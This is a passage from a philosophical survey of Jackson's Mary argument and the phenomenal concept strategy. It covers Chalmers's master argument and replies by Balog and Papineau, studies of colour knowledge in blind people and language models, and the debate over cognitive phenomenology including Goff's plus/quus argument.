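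Three of the five also co-wrote the study, so they knew beforehand which cones the laser would stimulate. They could predict that the colour would lie beyond ordinary greens, but they still had to look to find out how it appeared. That fits Jackson's account, but a physicalist can easily reply that a researcher who knows about cones knows very little about what the rest of the brain will do. The vision scientist John Barbur denied that olo was a new colour and called it a more saturated green. If he is right, olo resembles Hume's missing shade of blue, which someone might imagine from the shades on either side, whereas Mary has no neighbouring colours to start from.

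Other studies test how much of the *structure* of colour people can learn from words. Orange is more like red than like blue, and sighted people's judgments of similarity place the colours roughly in a circle. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, found that people who had been blind since early in life judged the similarities between named colours much as sighted people did. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but that the two groups reasoned alike about colour, for example about which kinds of object are likely to have a consistent colour and why.

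Language models learn some of the same structure from text. Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found that text-only models' representations of colour words partly matched a standard map of how similar colours look to people, and matched it better for warm colours than for cool ones. Kawakita and colleagues (2024) compared people's similarity judgments for 93 colours with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using a method that aligns two sets of similarities without information about which colours correspond. GPT-4's judgments aligned closely with those of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's aligned less closely.

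This last result partly supports Dennett. If the pattern of similarities between colours is asymmetric enough to show which colour is which, then someone who knew the pattern and saw a wide range of colours could work out their names. Marianna went wrong partly because she saw only four slides and knew nothing about how the colours were related. But even someone who knew the pattern would have to see the colours and notice how alike they looked before naming them.

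Words seem to convey the senses less well than they convey other things. *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (Xu et al., 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The models agreed with people best on features such as how emotional a word is, less well on sensory features, and worst on features tied to bodily movement. Later models may close this gap, but a model that had recovered the whole pattern of similarities between colours would have learned only something Mary already knew in her room.

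## Zombie Mary, and whether the way we think about feelings explains the gap

Type-B physicalists who say Mary gains only a new way of thinking about a brain state still have to explain why nobody could reason from the old way of thinking to the new one.

Most physicalists who accept the gap look for its explanation in phenomenal concepts, the concepts we use to think of an experience by how it feels. On this proposal, which Stoljar named the *phenomenal concept strategy*, feeling and the physical facts can be separated only in our thinking.

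Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, describe phenomenal concepts as *conceptually isolated*, meaning that no description in terms of physics, function or information implies that one of them applies. They use this to explain the familiar puzzles. Mary can't work out in her room what red is like, because the thought she lacks requires a concept she can get only by seeing red. We can conceive of zombies because, however fully we describe a creature's body, we can still think "but it might lack *this*" without contradicting ourselves. An explanation in terms of neurons never seems to explain the feeling, because it contains none of the concepts we used to ask the question. If this is right, the puzzles would arise even if feelings were physical.

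### Four accounts of phenomenal concepts

Supporters of the strategy disagree about what makes phenomenal concepts special. Loar, whose 1990 paper is the classic statement of the strategy, took them to be *recognitional*. Someone walking in a desert may notice a kind of cactus and later think "there's another one of those" without knowing its name or anything about its biology. A botanist may describe the same species without the walker realising it. The walker recognises the cactus by its look, which is distinct from the species itself. Loar thought feelings are different in this respect, because we recognise a pain by how it hurts, and the hurt is the pain.

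Carruthers and Veillet add that most recognitional concepts are linked to other concepts. For example, we may withdraw the judgment that something was red if we learn that the lighting was odd. They think phenomenal concepts have no such links.

Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin emphasise that we use separate mental faculties to apply our concepts of feelings and our concepts of brain states. A neurologist with a headache can tell by introspection that her head hurts, but to find out which of her neurons are firing she has to look at a scan and reason from a theory. Her concepts of the pain and of the neural firing play such different roles in her thinking that, on Hill's view, we should expect them to seem unconnected even if they refer to the same thing.

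Perry and Jenann Ismael compare phenomenal concepts with *indexicals*, words such as "now" and "I" that refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. Someone could know the whole history of the universe, with a date and time for every event, and still not know what time it is now. When they find out, they don't discover a time that the history left out. Mary's discovery could be similar if she learns only that *this* is the state people are in when they see red, where "this" picks out a state of her own brain.

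Others, including Block and Balog, think that a phenomenal concept contains the experience it refers to. A quotation similarly contains the word it mentions, and David Papineau recalls in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* that he once explained phenomenal concepts on this model. Someone with toothache who thinks "I had *this* last week" would be using the toothache to think about toothaches.

Papineau has since given up the comparison with quotation, which he had treated as a kind of pointing, because a word like "that" refers to different things on different occasions, whereas someone's concept of how red looks always refers to the same look and lets them build up knowledge about it. In his new account, someone who sees a bird in the garden stores a sensory pattern, or *template*, which they can reactivate by seeing the bird again or imagining it. They attach what they learn to this template,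 and the kind of fact they attach shows what they are thinking about. If they attach the fact that the bird has a missing claw, they are thinking about that particular bird, and if they attach the fact that it eats seeds, they are thinking about the species. They can also use the template to think about the *experience* of seeing the bird, by attaching facts such as that it vanishes when they close their eyes and goes fuzzy when they are tired.

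On both of Papineau's accounts, we have to use an experience, or an imagined version of it, to think about it in this way. The new account also explains why Mary must see red first. People are born with few templates, if any, and acquire the rest through experience. Papineau accepts that this is an accident of biology. If Mary had been born with the template for red, she could have imagined red in her room and would have had nothing to find out when she left.

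One objection is that Mary can later think, truly, "I am neither having nor imagining that experience", which should be impossible if every thought about the experience has to contain it. Papineau replies that she can copy what she knows into a mental file with no sensory pattern attached, just as we can think about a bird without picturing it.

### What any version has to do

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that the strategy must fail whichever account of phenomenal concepts we choose. Every version relies on some key psychological feature, such as having concepts that contain experiences. Let C be the claim that human beings have this feature. The physicalist then needs three things:

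- C is true of us.
- C explains why we face the epistemic gap.
- Physics can explain, at least in principle, why C is true of us.

Without the last requirement, the physicalist would only have replaced a gap between brains and feelings with a gap between brains and concepts. A dualist could then say that our concepts have the special feature because we have non-physical feelings. Chalmers notes that some supporters, including Loar, don't commit to this requirement, but he thinks they need it to defend physicalism.

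Chalmers grants that meeting all three requirements would strongly support physicalism. We would still lack a physical explanation of consciousness, but we could explain in physical terms why we can't find one.

### The master argument

Let P be the complete physical truth, as before, and let E describe our *epistemic situation*, which covers whether our beliefs about consciousness are true, whether they are justified, and whether they are informative, as Mary's new belief about red seems to be. Two people can share an epistemic situation even if their beliefs are about different things. Someone on Twin Earth who thinks "water is refreshing" is thinking about XYZ, but their belief is as true and as well justified as ours.

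Chalmers calls his objection the *master argument* and summarises it like this:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and E is false.
2. If so, then either it is conceivable that P is true and C is false, or it is conceivable that C is true and E is false.
3. If it is conceivable that P is true and C is false, P cannot explain C.
4. If it is conceivable that C is true and E is false, C cannot explain E.
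5. So either P cannot explain C, or C cannot explain E.

According to the first line, we can conceive of zombies that don't share our epistemic situation. The second line follows because such a zombie either has the key feature or doesn't. If it doesn't, we have conceived of the physical facts without the feature. If it does, we have conceived of the feature without our epistemic situation. Either way, the physicalist's explanation has a gap.

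In the third and fourth lines, "explain" has a demanding sense. Facts about H2O molecules explain why water is liquid because someone who fully understood them would see that it must be liquid. If that person could still coherently suppose that the water was solid, the explanation would be incomplete. Physicalists who accept the epistemic gap usually accept this standard, because it is the standard by which physics seems not to explain feeling. The argument doesn't assume that whatever is conceivable is possible.

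Some philosophers, including Block and Robert Stalnaker, argue that even our explanation of water fails this standard. Chalmers thinks they are wrong about water. He adds that if such a reply closed the gap between physics and our concepts, it would also close the original gap between physics and feeling, so physicalists would not need a theory of phenomenal concepts.

Physicalists also have to describe the key feature carefully. If C said outright that we have concepts of *feelings*, zombies would lack the feature by definition. Chalmers therefore lets physicalists describe it neutrally, for example as having concepts of a certain kind that people apply when they are in certain perceptual states. This leaves open whether a zombie has such concepts.

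He also grants the physicalist, for the sake of argument, that zombies have beliefs. If they couldn't have beliefs, they presumably couldn't have concepts either, and explaining physically why we have concepts would be as hard as explaining why we have feelings. The strategy would then fail, so anyone who agrees with Smithies that belief depends on conscious judgment can reject it without the rest of the master argument.

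Carruthers and Veillet agree that the phenomenal concept strategy assumes a thought can be about something even if the thinker feels nothing. They defend this assumption by pointing out that cognitive scientists often explain behaviour by what people's mental states represent, without mentioning feelings. So physicalists who use phenomenal concepts to explain why feeling seems separable from the physical facts have to accept one half of separatism, that thinking does not depend on feeling.

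### Zombie Mary, the zombie realist and the Yogis

The master argument depends mainly on its first claim, that a zombie would not share our epistemic situation. Chalmers supports this claim with three cases.

Zombie Mary is a physical copy of Mary who grows up in a copy of her room. When they leave their rooms, the same neurons fire in both of them, and if Mary says "So that's what red looks like!", zombie Mary says so too. Both can now sort red things by sight and think "I am in *this* state now", where "this" refers to whatever state the thinker is in. But Mary learns something substantial about how red looks, and Chalmers thinks zombie Mary has nothing corresponding to learn, because "all is dark inside".

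The second case is Chalmers's debate between two zombie philosophers. The zombie realist says that zombies are conscious in a sense that no functional definition captures, and the zombie eliminativist denies it. In the same debate about us, dualists and type-B physicalists would both side with the realist, but Chalmers thinks the eliminativist is right about zombies. If so, the zombie realist's belief is false even though our corresponding belief is true.

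The third case is a reply to Balog, who argued in 1999 that a zombie's word "pain" refers to one of its brain states. She imagined people called *Yogis*, who have feelings like ours but can also directly recognise some of their own brain states that don't feel like anything. Perhaps a zombie could think about its own states in the same way. Suppose a Yogi notices a new state like this and calls it "flurg". Chalmers thinks the Yogi has learned little more than that this sort of state is this sort of state. If she then finds out which brain state makes her judge that she is in flurg, she will have no more questions about what flurg is. Mary, however, could know which brain state makes her judge that she is seeing red and still be puzzled by the nature of the experience.

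The quarrel between the zombies is the weakest of these cases because it depends on what zombies' words refer to, which is the point Balog disputes. Chalmers therefore moves on to zombie Mary, but someone who doubts that our knowledge of feelings is special may not share his view of her either. The Yogis are more useful because they are conscious people, so we can ask what they would find puzzling without deciding what zombies know. Their case suggests that being able to recognise a state directly isn't enough to produce an epistemic gap, so a physicalist has to say what else phenomenal concepts involve.

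### Applying the argument to the four accounts

Chalmers calls an account of phenomenal concepts *thin* if physics could explain the feature it relies on but that feature doesn't explain what Mary learns, and *thick* if the feature explains what Mary learns but physics can't explain the feature.

He thinks the indexical account explains too little. If someone with complete objective knowledge doesn't know that it is now four o'clock, their ignorance depends on their own position in time, and nobody considering the same facts from outside that position could be ignorant in that way. But anyone who had never seen colour could be ignorant of what the tomato looks like to Mary, wherever and whenever they lived. Mary can also discover that *this* state has a certain feel, which would not be a discovery if her concept of the feel meant only "this".

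The account based on separate faculties also explains too little if we describe the faculties purely by what they do. It shows why we can't infer conclusions about pain from premises about neurons. But a zombie would be equally unable to make these inferences, and Mary comes to know something, which a failure to connect two sets of beliefs doesn't explain.

A physicalist might reply that it is enough to explain why we can't make the inferences, or why we *believe* there is a gap. Chalmers answers that the arguments against physicalism are about knowledge and truth. The knowledge argument, for example, starts from the claim that Mary learns a new truth. An explanation of why we would believe in a gap even if there were none might help type-A physicalists, who think the belief is false, but type-B physicalists think the belief is true.

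For the quotational account, Chalmers asks what we would expect if an engineer built a system to its specifications. The system would use one of its own internal states as part of a thought about that state. If the engineer swapped this state for another that did the same job, there is no reason to think the system would notice. On this thin description, it would know that it was in *this* state but nothing about what the state was like. On a thick description, which specifies that the internal state is a *feeling*, we can reasonably expect the system to know how it feels, but we have then assumed what physics was supposed to explain.

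The recognitional account has the same problem. Chalmers counts Loar's own version as thick because Loar assumes that we recognise our feelings directly and doesn't explain how we could recognise a brain state that way.

### Do zombies know as much as we do?

Carruthers and Veillet ask whether Chalmers uses "phenomenal concept" in two senses. Zombies lack phenomenal concepts if we describe them from the inside, as the concepts we use for *these* feelings, but have them if we describe them from the outside, as isolated concepts that people apply to certain perceptual states. They then restate his master argument so that it no longer relies on the ambiguity. Malatesti, in *Thinking about Phenomenal Concepts*, also holds that the charge of ambiguity doesn't defeat the argument.

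Their main reply is that zombies do share our epistemic situation. They borrow Chalmers's point about Twin Earth, that two people's beliefs can be equally true and equally well supported while being about different things. Zombies have what Chalmers called *schmenomenal* states, which do everything our feelings do but feel like nothing. When zombie Mary says "So that's what red looks like!", she is thinking about one of these states, and her thought is true. She has learned as much as Mary, but about something else. The zombie realist is right too, because he uses "consciousness" to refer to something zombies have.

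Chalmers had already considered this reply. He allows that we may be able to conceive of creatures who know some other kind of inner state as well as we know our feelings, but he says that when we conceive of zombies, we are thinking of creatures with nothing of that sort to know. Carruthers and Veillet answer that their account respects this intuition well enough, because its zombies still feel nothing. These zombies have other states that give them just as much to know, but those states don't make up for the missing feelings.

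To support their reply, Carruthers and Veillet imagine that Chalmers's zombie twin tries to conceive of a zombie twin of its own. Since its concepts for its inner states are also isolated, it can think "there could be a physical copy of me that lacks *this*" without finding a contradiction. It will also insist that Mary learns something and that no physical theory explains its inner states. Its isolated concepts explain these thoughts, since it has no feelings that could. Chalmers has the same kind of concepts and reasons in the same way, so they conclude that the concepts explain his thoughts as well. They add that this would hold even if the zombie's words referred to nothing, just as a child's belief in Santa can explain why he behaves well in December.

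This lets the physicalist use the paradox of phenomenal judgment as support. It is a strong argument that isolated concepts explain why people *judge* that there is a gap, but a weaker explanation of how Mary *knows* what red is like. Chalmers thinks her experience itself justifies her belief, so he can agree that she and zombie Mary reach the same judgment by the same steps and still say that only Mary has the knowledge.

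Carruthers and Veillet object that this makes feeling part of our epistemic situation, and that nobody offered the strategy as an explanation of feeling. They are right that asking for one would be unfair. But type-B physicalists grant that Mary gains knowledge about a feeling, so they need to explain that knowledge. If their explanation works equally well for zombie Mary, they have to accept that she gains knowledge of the same quality even though she feels nothing.

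Murillo-Lara (2023), in *Leaving the Dream Behind*, takes the opposite approach. He agrees that zombies don't share our epistemic situation and says this is because they lack some of our beliefs, namely those by which we truly attribute feelings to ourselves. A zombie that believes it is not in pain is right. He argues that a true belief about one's own feeling depends on that feeling, much as a belief based on sight depends on the object seen. A zombie has no feelings, so it can't have these beliefs and is not a psychological copy of us. If the key feature belongs only to creatures with our whole psychology, zombies don't have it, and so they are no evidence that it fails to explain our knowledge.

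This avoids making the account thin but seems to make it thick, because if we can conceive of a physical copy of a person without the key feature, physics doesn't explain that feature in the sense the master argument requires. Murillo-Lara answers with Andreas Elpidorou's argument that the gap between physics and phenomenal concepts is just the old gap between physics and feeling. Type-B physicalists promised only to explain that gap in a way compatible with physicalism, not to close it.

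### Accepting the new gap

*In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) gives the fullest argument that physicalists can accept the gap. Balog thinks that when we think of a current experience by how it feels, the experience is part of the thought, and our concept refers to the experience because it contains the experience. We can describe this fact in two ways. We can say that the thought contains a pain, which hurts, and that this explains why the thinker knows what pain is like. Or we can say that the thought contains a certain brain state, which physics could explain. Balog grants that physics can't explain the fact under the first description, and that the second description doesn't explain how we know what pain is like. She denies that this is a problem for physicalism, because physicalists hold that both descriptions are of the same fact.

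Whether an explanation makes sense to us often depends on how we describe the facts. For example, we understand why a bullet bounced off if we're told that it hit Superman, but not if we're told that it hit Clark Kent, although in the story these are the same event.

But someone who knew enough physical facts about Clark Kent could work out that he was Superman, whereas type-B physicalists say that no amount of physical knowledge would reveal that a brain state is a pain. Balog answers that a phenomenal concept refers to an experience by containing it, without describing it, so physical information gives us nothing to match with the concept. We should therefore expect the gap even if the feeling is physical.

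Chalmers objects that a physicalist who accepts a new gap between physics and phenomenal concepts needs some other reason to think such gaps are harmless. A physicalist who has such a reason could have applied it to the original gap without the theory of concepts. Balog replies that Chalmers also assumes what he needs to prove, because he relies on the principle that such gaps imply a difference in the world. Her account is meant to explain why that principle seems true although it is false.

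Balog calls the result a stalemate, because each side can defeat the other if granted its own assumption. The dualist assumes that the gap reveals something non-physical, and the physicalist assumes that a purely physical world with feelings in it is conceivable. She finds this puzzling, since reasoning alone should be able to settle both questions. She thinks we can choose between the two views only by comparing them as whole theories, for instance by how simple they are and how well they explain the mind's effects on the body.

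Malatesti also concludes that the master argument doesn't advance the debate, and offers a counter-dilemma to show this. This seems right for the debate over whether physicalism is true, and Chalmers himself says the argument isn't meant to refute type-B physicalism. He thinks the most reasonable response for a type-B physicalist is to accept the new gap. But the argument does limit what the strategy can achieve. Supporters had hoped for a physical account of our concepts that would also explain our knowledge of our feelings, and Balog agrees with Chalmers that no account does both under a single description. She can still defend physicalism by saying that it is consistent with the gap, but her account gives a dualist no new reason to become a physicalist.

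### Papineau and the intuition that mind and brain are distinct

Papineau concedes less than Balog. He thinks an account of phenomenal concepts in physical or functional terms explains our relation to our feelings perfectly well, even though it would apply to zombies too. Zombie Mary has to leave her room to get the template for red. When she does, she learns more than "I am in this state now", because she acquires a lasting concept that she can use again. Papineau isn't worried that we conceive of her as feeling nothing, since he thinks any real physical copy of Mary would feel what Mary feels.

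Papineau has a similar answer to the claim that there is a new gap between physics and phenomenal concepts. If we think of those concepts in terms of how it feels to use them, we are using phenomenal concepts again, so whatever explained the original gap will explain this one. If Chalmers then asks about a further gap at the next level, Papineau is "happy to go on as long as he is".

Silicon copies are harder for Papineau to deal with than zombies. Suppose feeling depends on biology, so that a silicon copy of Mary with the same functional organisation would feel nothing. Papineau doubts this but grants it for the sake of argument. He dismisses the zombie as impossible, but he can't dismiss the silicon copy that way, and she too would leave her room, acquire a new concept and be struck by it. He accepts the consequence that her access to her silicon states is as good as our access to our feelings.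 Silicon philosophers could even point out that we lack something they have.

This position is consistent, but it is hard to believe that someone in pain has no better access to the pain than an unfeeling machine has to its circuits. Papineau thinks this difficulty comes from a mistaken intuition that feelings are something more than brain states. He says most people have this intuition before they do any philosophy and that he still has it himself.

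Papineau thinks this intuition also makes zombies seem possible. Kripke thought physicalists had to explain why it seems that pain *might not have been* a brain state, even if it is one. Papineau replies that pain seems *not to be* a brain state. Similarly, someone who thinks Cicero and Tully were two different Romans is mistaken about how many men there were, and doesn't have the strange thought that one man might have been two.

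Papineau traces the intuition to the way we use feelings to think about them. When we think of pain by how it feels, we have a pain or imagine a faint version of one, but when we think of it as activity in certain neurons, we do neither. The thought about neurons leaves out the pain in the sense that it doesn't include the feeling. Papineau believes we conclude from this that the thought isn't about the pain. That is a fallacy, because few thoughts contain what they are about. We can think about measles, for instance, without having it.

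In *Papineau's Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition*, William S. Robinson (2007), an epiphenomenalist, says a lot depends on whether this explanation works. Dualists and physicalists both have to give up one of three plausible claims: that feelings are distinct from brain states, that feelings affect what we do, and that physical events have complete physical causes. An explanation that made one of these claims easier to give up could therefore break the deadlock.

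Robinson finds it no more plausible that seeing red is a property of neurons than that the shape of a harp is the same property as its sound. He argues that Papineau hasn't given the best explanation of why the first claim seems implausible to us, and offers an alternative that is compatible with dualism and doesn't depend on anyone having committed a fallacy.

Another reason to doubt Papineau's explanation is that a thought can leave out a feeling without producing the intuition. A dentist's receptionist can write "toothache" in the appointment book without feeling or imagining one. Her thought leaves out the pain just as much as a thought about neurons does, but she isn't tempted to conclude that it is about something other than the pain. Papineau could say that she learned long ago to connect the word with the feeling. But then the intuition should also fade in people who have long connected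 feelings with brain states, and Papineau says that it persists even in people who are convinced that physicalism is true.

### An illusionist way out

Sasaki (2025), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and the Master Argument*, reviews the existing replies and proposes a new one, the "illusionist option", as a promising direction. Illusionists think that experiences only seem to have qualia. On this view, Mary doesn't learn about a quale when she sees red, so an explanation of what she learns can also apply to zombie Mary without leaving anything out. Illusionists still have to explain why Mary is so convinced that she has learned about one, and isolated concepts might be part of that explanation.

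This would avoid the master argument, but only by giving up part of the strategy's appeal. Chalmers directed the argument at physicalists who accept that we are conscious and that the gap is real. Many of them adopted the strategy so that they could accept both and remain physicalists.

### Explaining the gap and explaining feeling

If the strategy succeeds, physics can explain why we have isolated concepts and why these make us find a gap between brains and feelings. Carruthers and Veillet say that we could then draw either a weaker or a stronger conclusion.

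The weaker conclusion is that the gap is not evidence for or against physicalism. We would expect to find it in a purely physical world, and also in a world with non-physical feelings if its inhabitants thought about those feelings with isolated concepts. In the same way, a white wall and a red wall both look red through red glass, so someone looking through it can't tell from the colour which wall is there.

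The stronger conclusion is that feelings are the same thing as the perceptual states to which we apply these concepts. Carruthers and Veillet think this is the most reasonable view once isolated concepts have explained all the puzzles. But explaining why we can't see a connection between two things doesn't show that they are one thing. A physicalist who draws this conclusion needs other support, such as the argument that feelings affect what we do and that physical events have complete physical causes.

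A physicalist might also say that once we accept that a feeling is a brain state, nothing is left to explain. Papineau thinks we ask how the brain "gives rise to" feelings only because we still half believe the two are separate. If he is right, we shouldn't expect an answer to why a certain brain state feels like pain, just as there is no answer to why Cicero was Tully.

Even so, explaining the gap would not show us which other beings have feelings. On Papineau's account of phenomenal concepts, a person and a silicon copy with the same functional organisation will both insist that they have feelings no physical theory can explain, whether or not the copy feels anything.

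## Mary and the word "plus", and whether thinking has a feel of its own

The phenomenal concept strategy assumes that a zombie could have concepts and think with them. Some philosophers reject this because they think thinking has a feel of its own, beyond the images, inner speech and emotions that come with it. They call this feel *cognitive phenomenology*. If they are right, a zombie would lack part of our thinking as well as our sensations.

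### Horgan and Tienson's case against separatism

Horgan and Tienson (2002) describe separatism as the view that pains and colour sensations have a feel but are not about anything, while beliefs and desires are about things but have no feel. They think both parts of this view are false.

When someone sees a red pen on a table, the red looks like a property of the pen, and the pen seems to be in a certain place in the room. A pain seems to be somewhere in the body, even if the limb it seems to be in has been amputated. So sensations already present things as being a certain way. Many physicalists accept this, and Jackson's later view of colour experience relies on it.

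The claim that thinking has a feel of its own is more controversial. According to Horgan and Tienson, consciously thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets, although both thoughts are about the same animals. They also hold that wondering whether rabbits have tails feels different from believing that they do, but that part of the experience is the same in both cases. They conclude that part of how a conscious thought feels belongs to its content, and part to the thinker's attitude to that content, such as wondering or believing.

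The obvious reply is that the words accompanying these thoughts make the difference. Horgan and Tienson answer that some conscious thoughts come without words. Someone working in a garage may reach for a tool that is out of sight, aware that it is in a certain cabinet, while talking about philosophy. They also point out that the same words can come with different experiences. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be a remark about guests or about going to see one's family, and "time flies" may be a remark about how quickly time passes or an order to time insects in a race. In an example they borrow from Strawson, two people hear the same speech but only one of them knows the language, and their experiences obviously differ.

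Horgan and Tienson go on to argue that the feel of an experience is enough to fix much of what it is about. Suppose a creature has always had experiences exactly like yours, though it may be only a brain in a vat. When you seem to see a picture hanging crooked, so does your duplicate. Both experiences would be accurate under the same conditions, and you would both seem to check them in the same way, perhaps with a level. Horgan and Tienson say the same about the thought that there is beer in the fridge. They accept that your surroundings help determine which particular person or thing you are thinking about.

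The view that feeling comes first and explains what thoughts are about is now increasingly counted among the main approaches, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*. But Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object that the view requires feels and contents to vary together, which these examples don't establish. A few cases where meaning and feel both differ do not show that every thought has a feel that fixes its meaning.

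### The conservative reply

In this debate, philosophers who think that all feeling is sensory are called *conservatives*, and their opponents *liberals*. Jesse Prinz defends the conservative view in the National Humanities Center's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010), arguing that consciousness is confined to the senses. Conservatives can accept that thinking feels like something. If I think that a banana is ripe enough to eat, I may hear the sentence in my head, picture the banana and feel hungry. On their view, the thought has no feel beyond the inner voice, the picture and the hunger.

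This explains the ambiguous sentence fairly well. If I hear "visiting relatives" as a remark about guests, I may picture an aunt on the sofa, whereas on the other reading I may picture a long drive. My sensory experience as a whole then differs even though the sounds are the same. *Finding the Feel* (2016) uses the familiar contrast between perceiving and thinking to challenge liberals, pointing out that smelling fresh coffee is very different from thinking that there is fresh coffee nearby. A conservative can say that only the smell has a feel of its own, but a liberal has to explain why two states with a feel and much the same content are so different.

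A blog post, *Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology*, replies that we must either accept that thinking has a feel of its own or deny that any thought is conscious. Conservatives will reject this choice, because they think a thought can be conscious through the words or images that express it.

Horgan and Tienson tell their readers to pay attention to their own experience. Wilson (2003) did so in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*. When he first thought that George Bush was President, the thought came with sights and sounds from a televised speech. He then doodled, walked round the room and had the same thought again, but "drew a blank". He adds that students who try the experiment give wildly different reports. Wilson also suggests that people may be *momentary zombies*, whose feeling sometimes lapses while their thinking carries on. This is easier to accept as a possibility than someone who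 lacks feeling altogether, and if it is possible, a thought can occur without its feel.

### The man who seems to speak Chinese

Images and emotions could explain why understanding feels different, so Horgan (2013) tried to describe, in a series of stages, a case in which they stay the same and only the understanding is missing. Fürst (2019) sets out and criticises these stages in *On the Conceivability of a Cognitive Phenomenology Zombie*.

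The series begins with John Searle's story of a man in a room who answers Chinese messages by following rules for symbols that mean nothing to him. At the next stage, a device attached to his brain applies the rules and makes him spontaneously decide to pick out the right symbols. Later stages add more of what a Chinese speaker has until, at the last stage, he lives among Chinese people, who take him to be fluent. The device now uses his beliefs, his desires and everything he sees and hears to produce suitable speech and movement. It also gives him the mental images, emotions and other sensory feelings he would have if he understood Chinese, and it suppresses any puzzlement about what is happening. He can't learn the language because he remembers nothing for more than thirty seconds.

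Horgan thinks it is obvious that this man understands no Chinese. The man behaves the same way and has all the same sensory feelings as a twin who does understand it, so Horgan infers that the man lacks the feel of understanding.

Fürst calls the man a cognitive phenomenology zombie. Unlike an ordinary zombie, he feels a great deal, and he is not a physical or functional copy of his twin, because a device does for him what the twin does for himself. His case therefore doesn't threaten physicalism directly, and is supposed to show only that thinking has a feel that sensation cannot supply.

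Whether we can conceive of the man depends on what "the same sensory feelings" means. Suppose he says in Chinese that there is a bottle of wine in the fridge. If his images and inner speech come to him already interpreted, as an image of wine in a fridge and words that mean there is wine there, then he has the thought and the case is incoherent. If they are only patches of colour and uninterpreted noise, and nothing outside feeling can give them a meaning, then his twin doesn't understand Chinese either unless we add a feel of understanding, which would assume what Horgan wants to prove.

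Fürst therefore proposes a reading that both sides can accept. The man pictures a dark bottle with a white label, looks forward to a glass of wine and walks to the kitchen. The feelings that come with this fit the thought that there is wine in the fridge, but they would also fit the thought that there is a Vermentino 2015 in the fridge or alcohol in the kitchen. They don't determine which thought he is having, so we can conceive of him having the feelings without any of these thoughts.

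On this reading, the liberal can still say that the man in Horgan's case lacks a feel that would fix the thought. But a conservative can say that he lacks only the use of the right concepts. His memory loss keeps him from connecting what he hears and pictures in Chinese with concepts such as "wine", and using a concept need not feel like anything. Fürst compares this with the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. On one account, the drawing gives everyone the same sensory experience, and someone who has just been looking at birds applies the concept "duck" to it. Fürst concludes that the two explanations fit the case equally well, and that the conservative one assumes less.

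A liberal might drop the memory loss from the story, but Fürst thinks it is part of what makes the man conceivable to both sides. The conservative explanation does imply that, for a moment, everything could feel the same to the man and his twin, although only one of them understands what he is saying. People who find that unbelievable will agree with Horgan, but they are then relying on the same judgment about their own experience that Wilson doesn't share.

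### Plus and quus

Even if thinking has a feel, a physicalist can say that this feel is physical. In 2012, Philip Goff used a puzzle that Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work to argue that it is hard to see how the feel of thinking could be physical.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates the puzzle with someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. They work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different operation, *quus*, which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

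| Calculation | Answer if "plus" means plus | Answer if "plus" means quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 + 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

The suggestion is crazy, but it is hard to say what makes it false. All the person's past answers fit both meanings. They may have learned a general rule for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule too. They may be disposed to answer 125, but nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for such numbers. Kripke also rejected the idea that meaning plus consists in having a special quale, because even if a certain tingle came with every use of the word, it would not make 125 the right answer.

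Horgan and Tienson would say that the feel of a thought is nothing like a tingle, because it is the feel of having that very meaning in mind. Goff's argument takes up this idea. He imagines Mary studying the brain of a man who hears and understands the word "plus". Saad (2024), in *Does Cognitive Phenomenology Support Dualism?*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. Mary knows every physical fact about what is going on inside the man.
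2. Consciousness is inside the head.
3. So if it is a physical fact that he experiences "plus" as having a certain meaning, Mary knows it.
4. Mary doesn't know which meaning he experiences the word as having.
5. When she gains access to his experience, she learns that he experiences "plus" as meaning plus and not quus.
6. So there is a non-physical fact about the feel of his thinking.

The second step rules out the most popular physicalist theories of meaning, which appeal to things outside the head, such as what usually causes a thought or what evolution shaped it to do. If the feel of a thought depends only on the brain, those theories can't explain it, and Mary has to find the difference between plus and quus in facts about neurons.

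### Saad's repair

Saad agrees with Goff that the feel of thinking strengthens the case for dualism, but thinks Goff's argument makes three unnecessary assumptions.

The first is that consciousness is inside the head. Saad points out that this claim about the world could turn out to be false, and that several theories reject it. For example, some philosophers hold that seeing a tomato consists partly in a relation to the tomato itself.

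Goff also assumes that we experience *meanings*. Someone could believe that thinking has a feel and still deny this. They might think that the feeling only helps to determine a meaning, or that it belongs to the act of judging or hoping and not to what we judge or hope.

Finally, Goff's Mary learns a negative fact, that the man does *not* experience the word as meaning quus. Physicalists already accept that some negative facts, such as the absence of ectoplasm angels, follow from physics only if we add that nothing else exists. Saad therefore lets Mary assume throughout that the positive facts she is reasoning from are all the positive facts there are. He also tells her everything about the man's sensory feelings, so that whatever she learns must be about his thinking. The repaired argument has only two premises:

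1. Mary knows all the physical facts, and all the facts about sensory feeling, concerning a person whose thinking has a feel of its own.
2. When she gains access to the feel of that person's thinking, she learns a further fact about it.
3. So there is a fact about the feel of thinking that is distinct from the physical facts and the facts about sensory feeling.

The first premise is part of the story. The second rests on an intuition like the one about red. Saad offers it only to people who already believe in cognitive phenomenology, and they can choose whichever example of such phenomenology they find most convincing.

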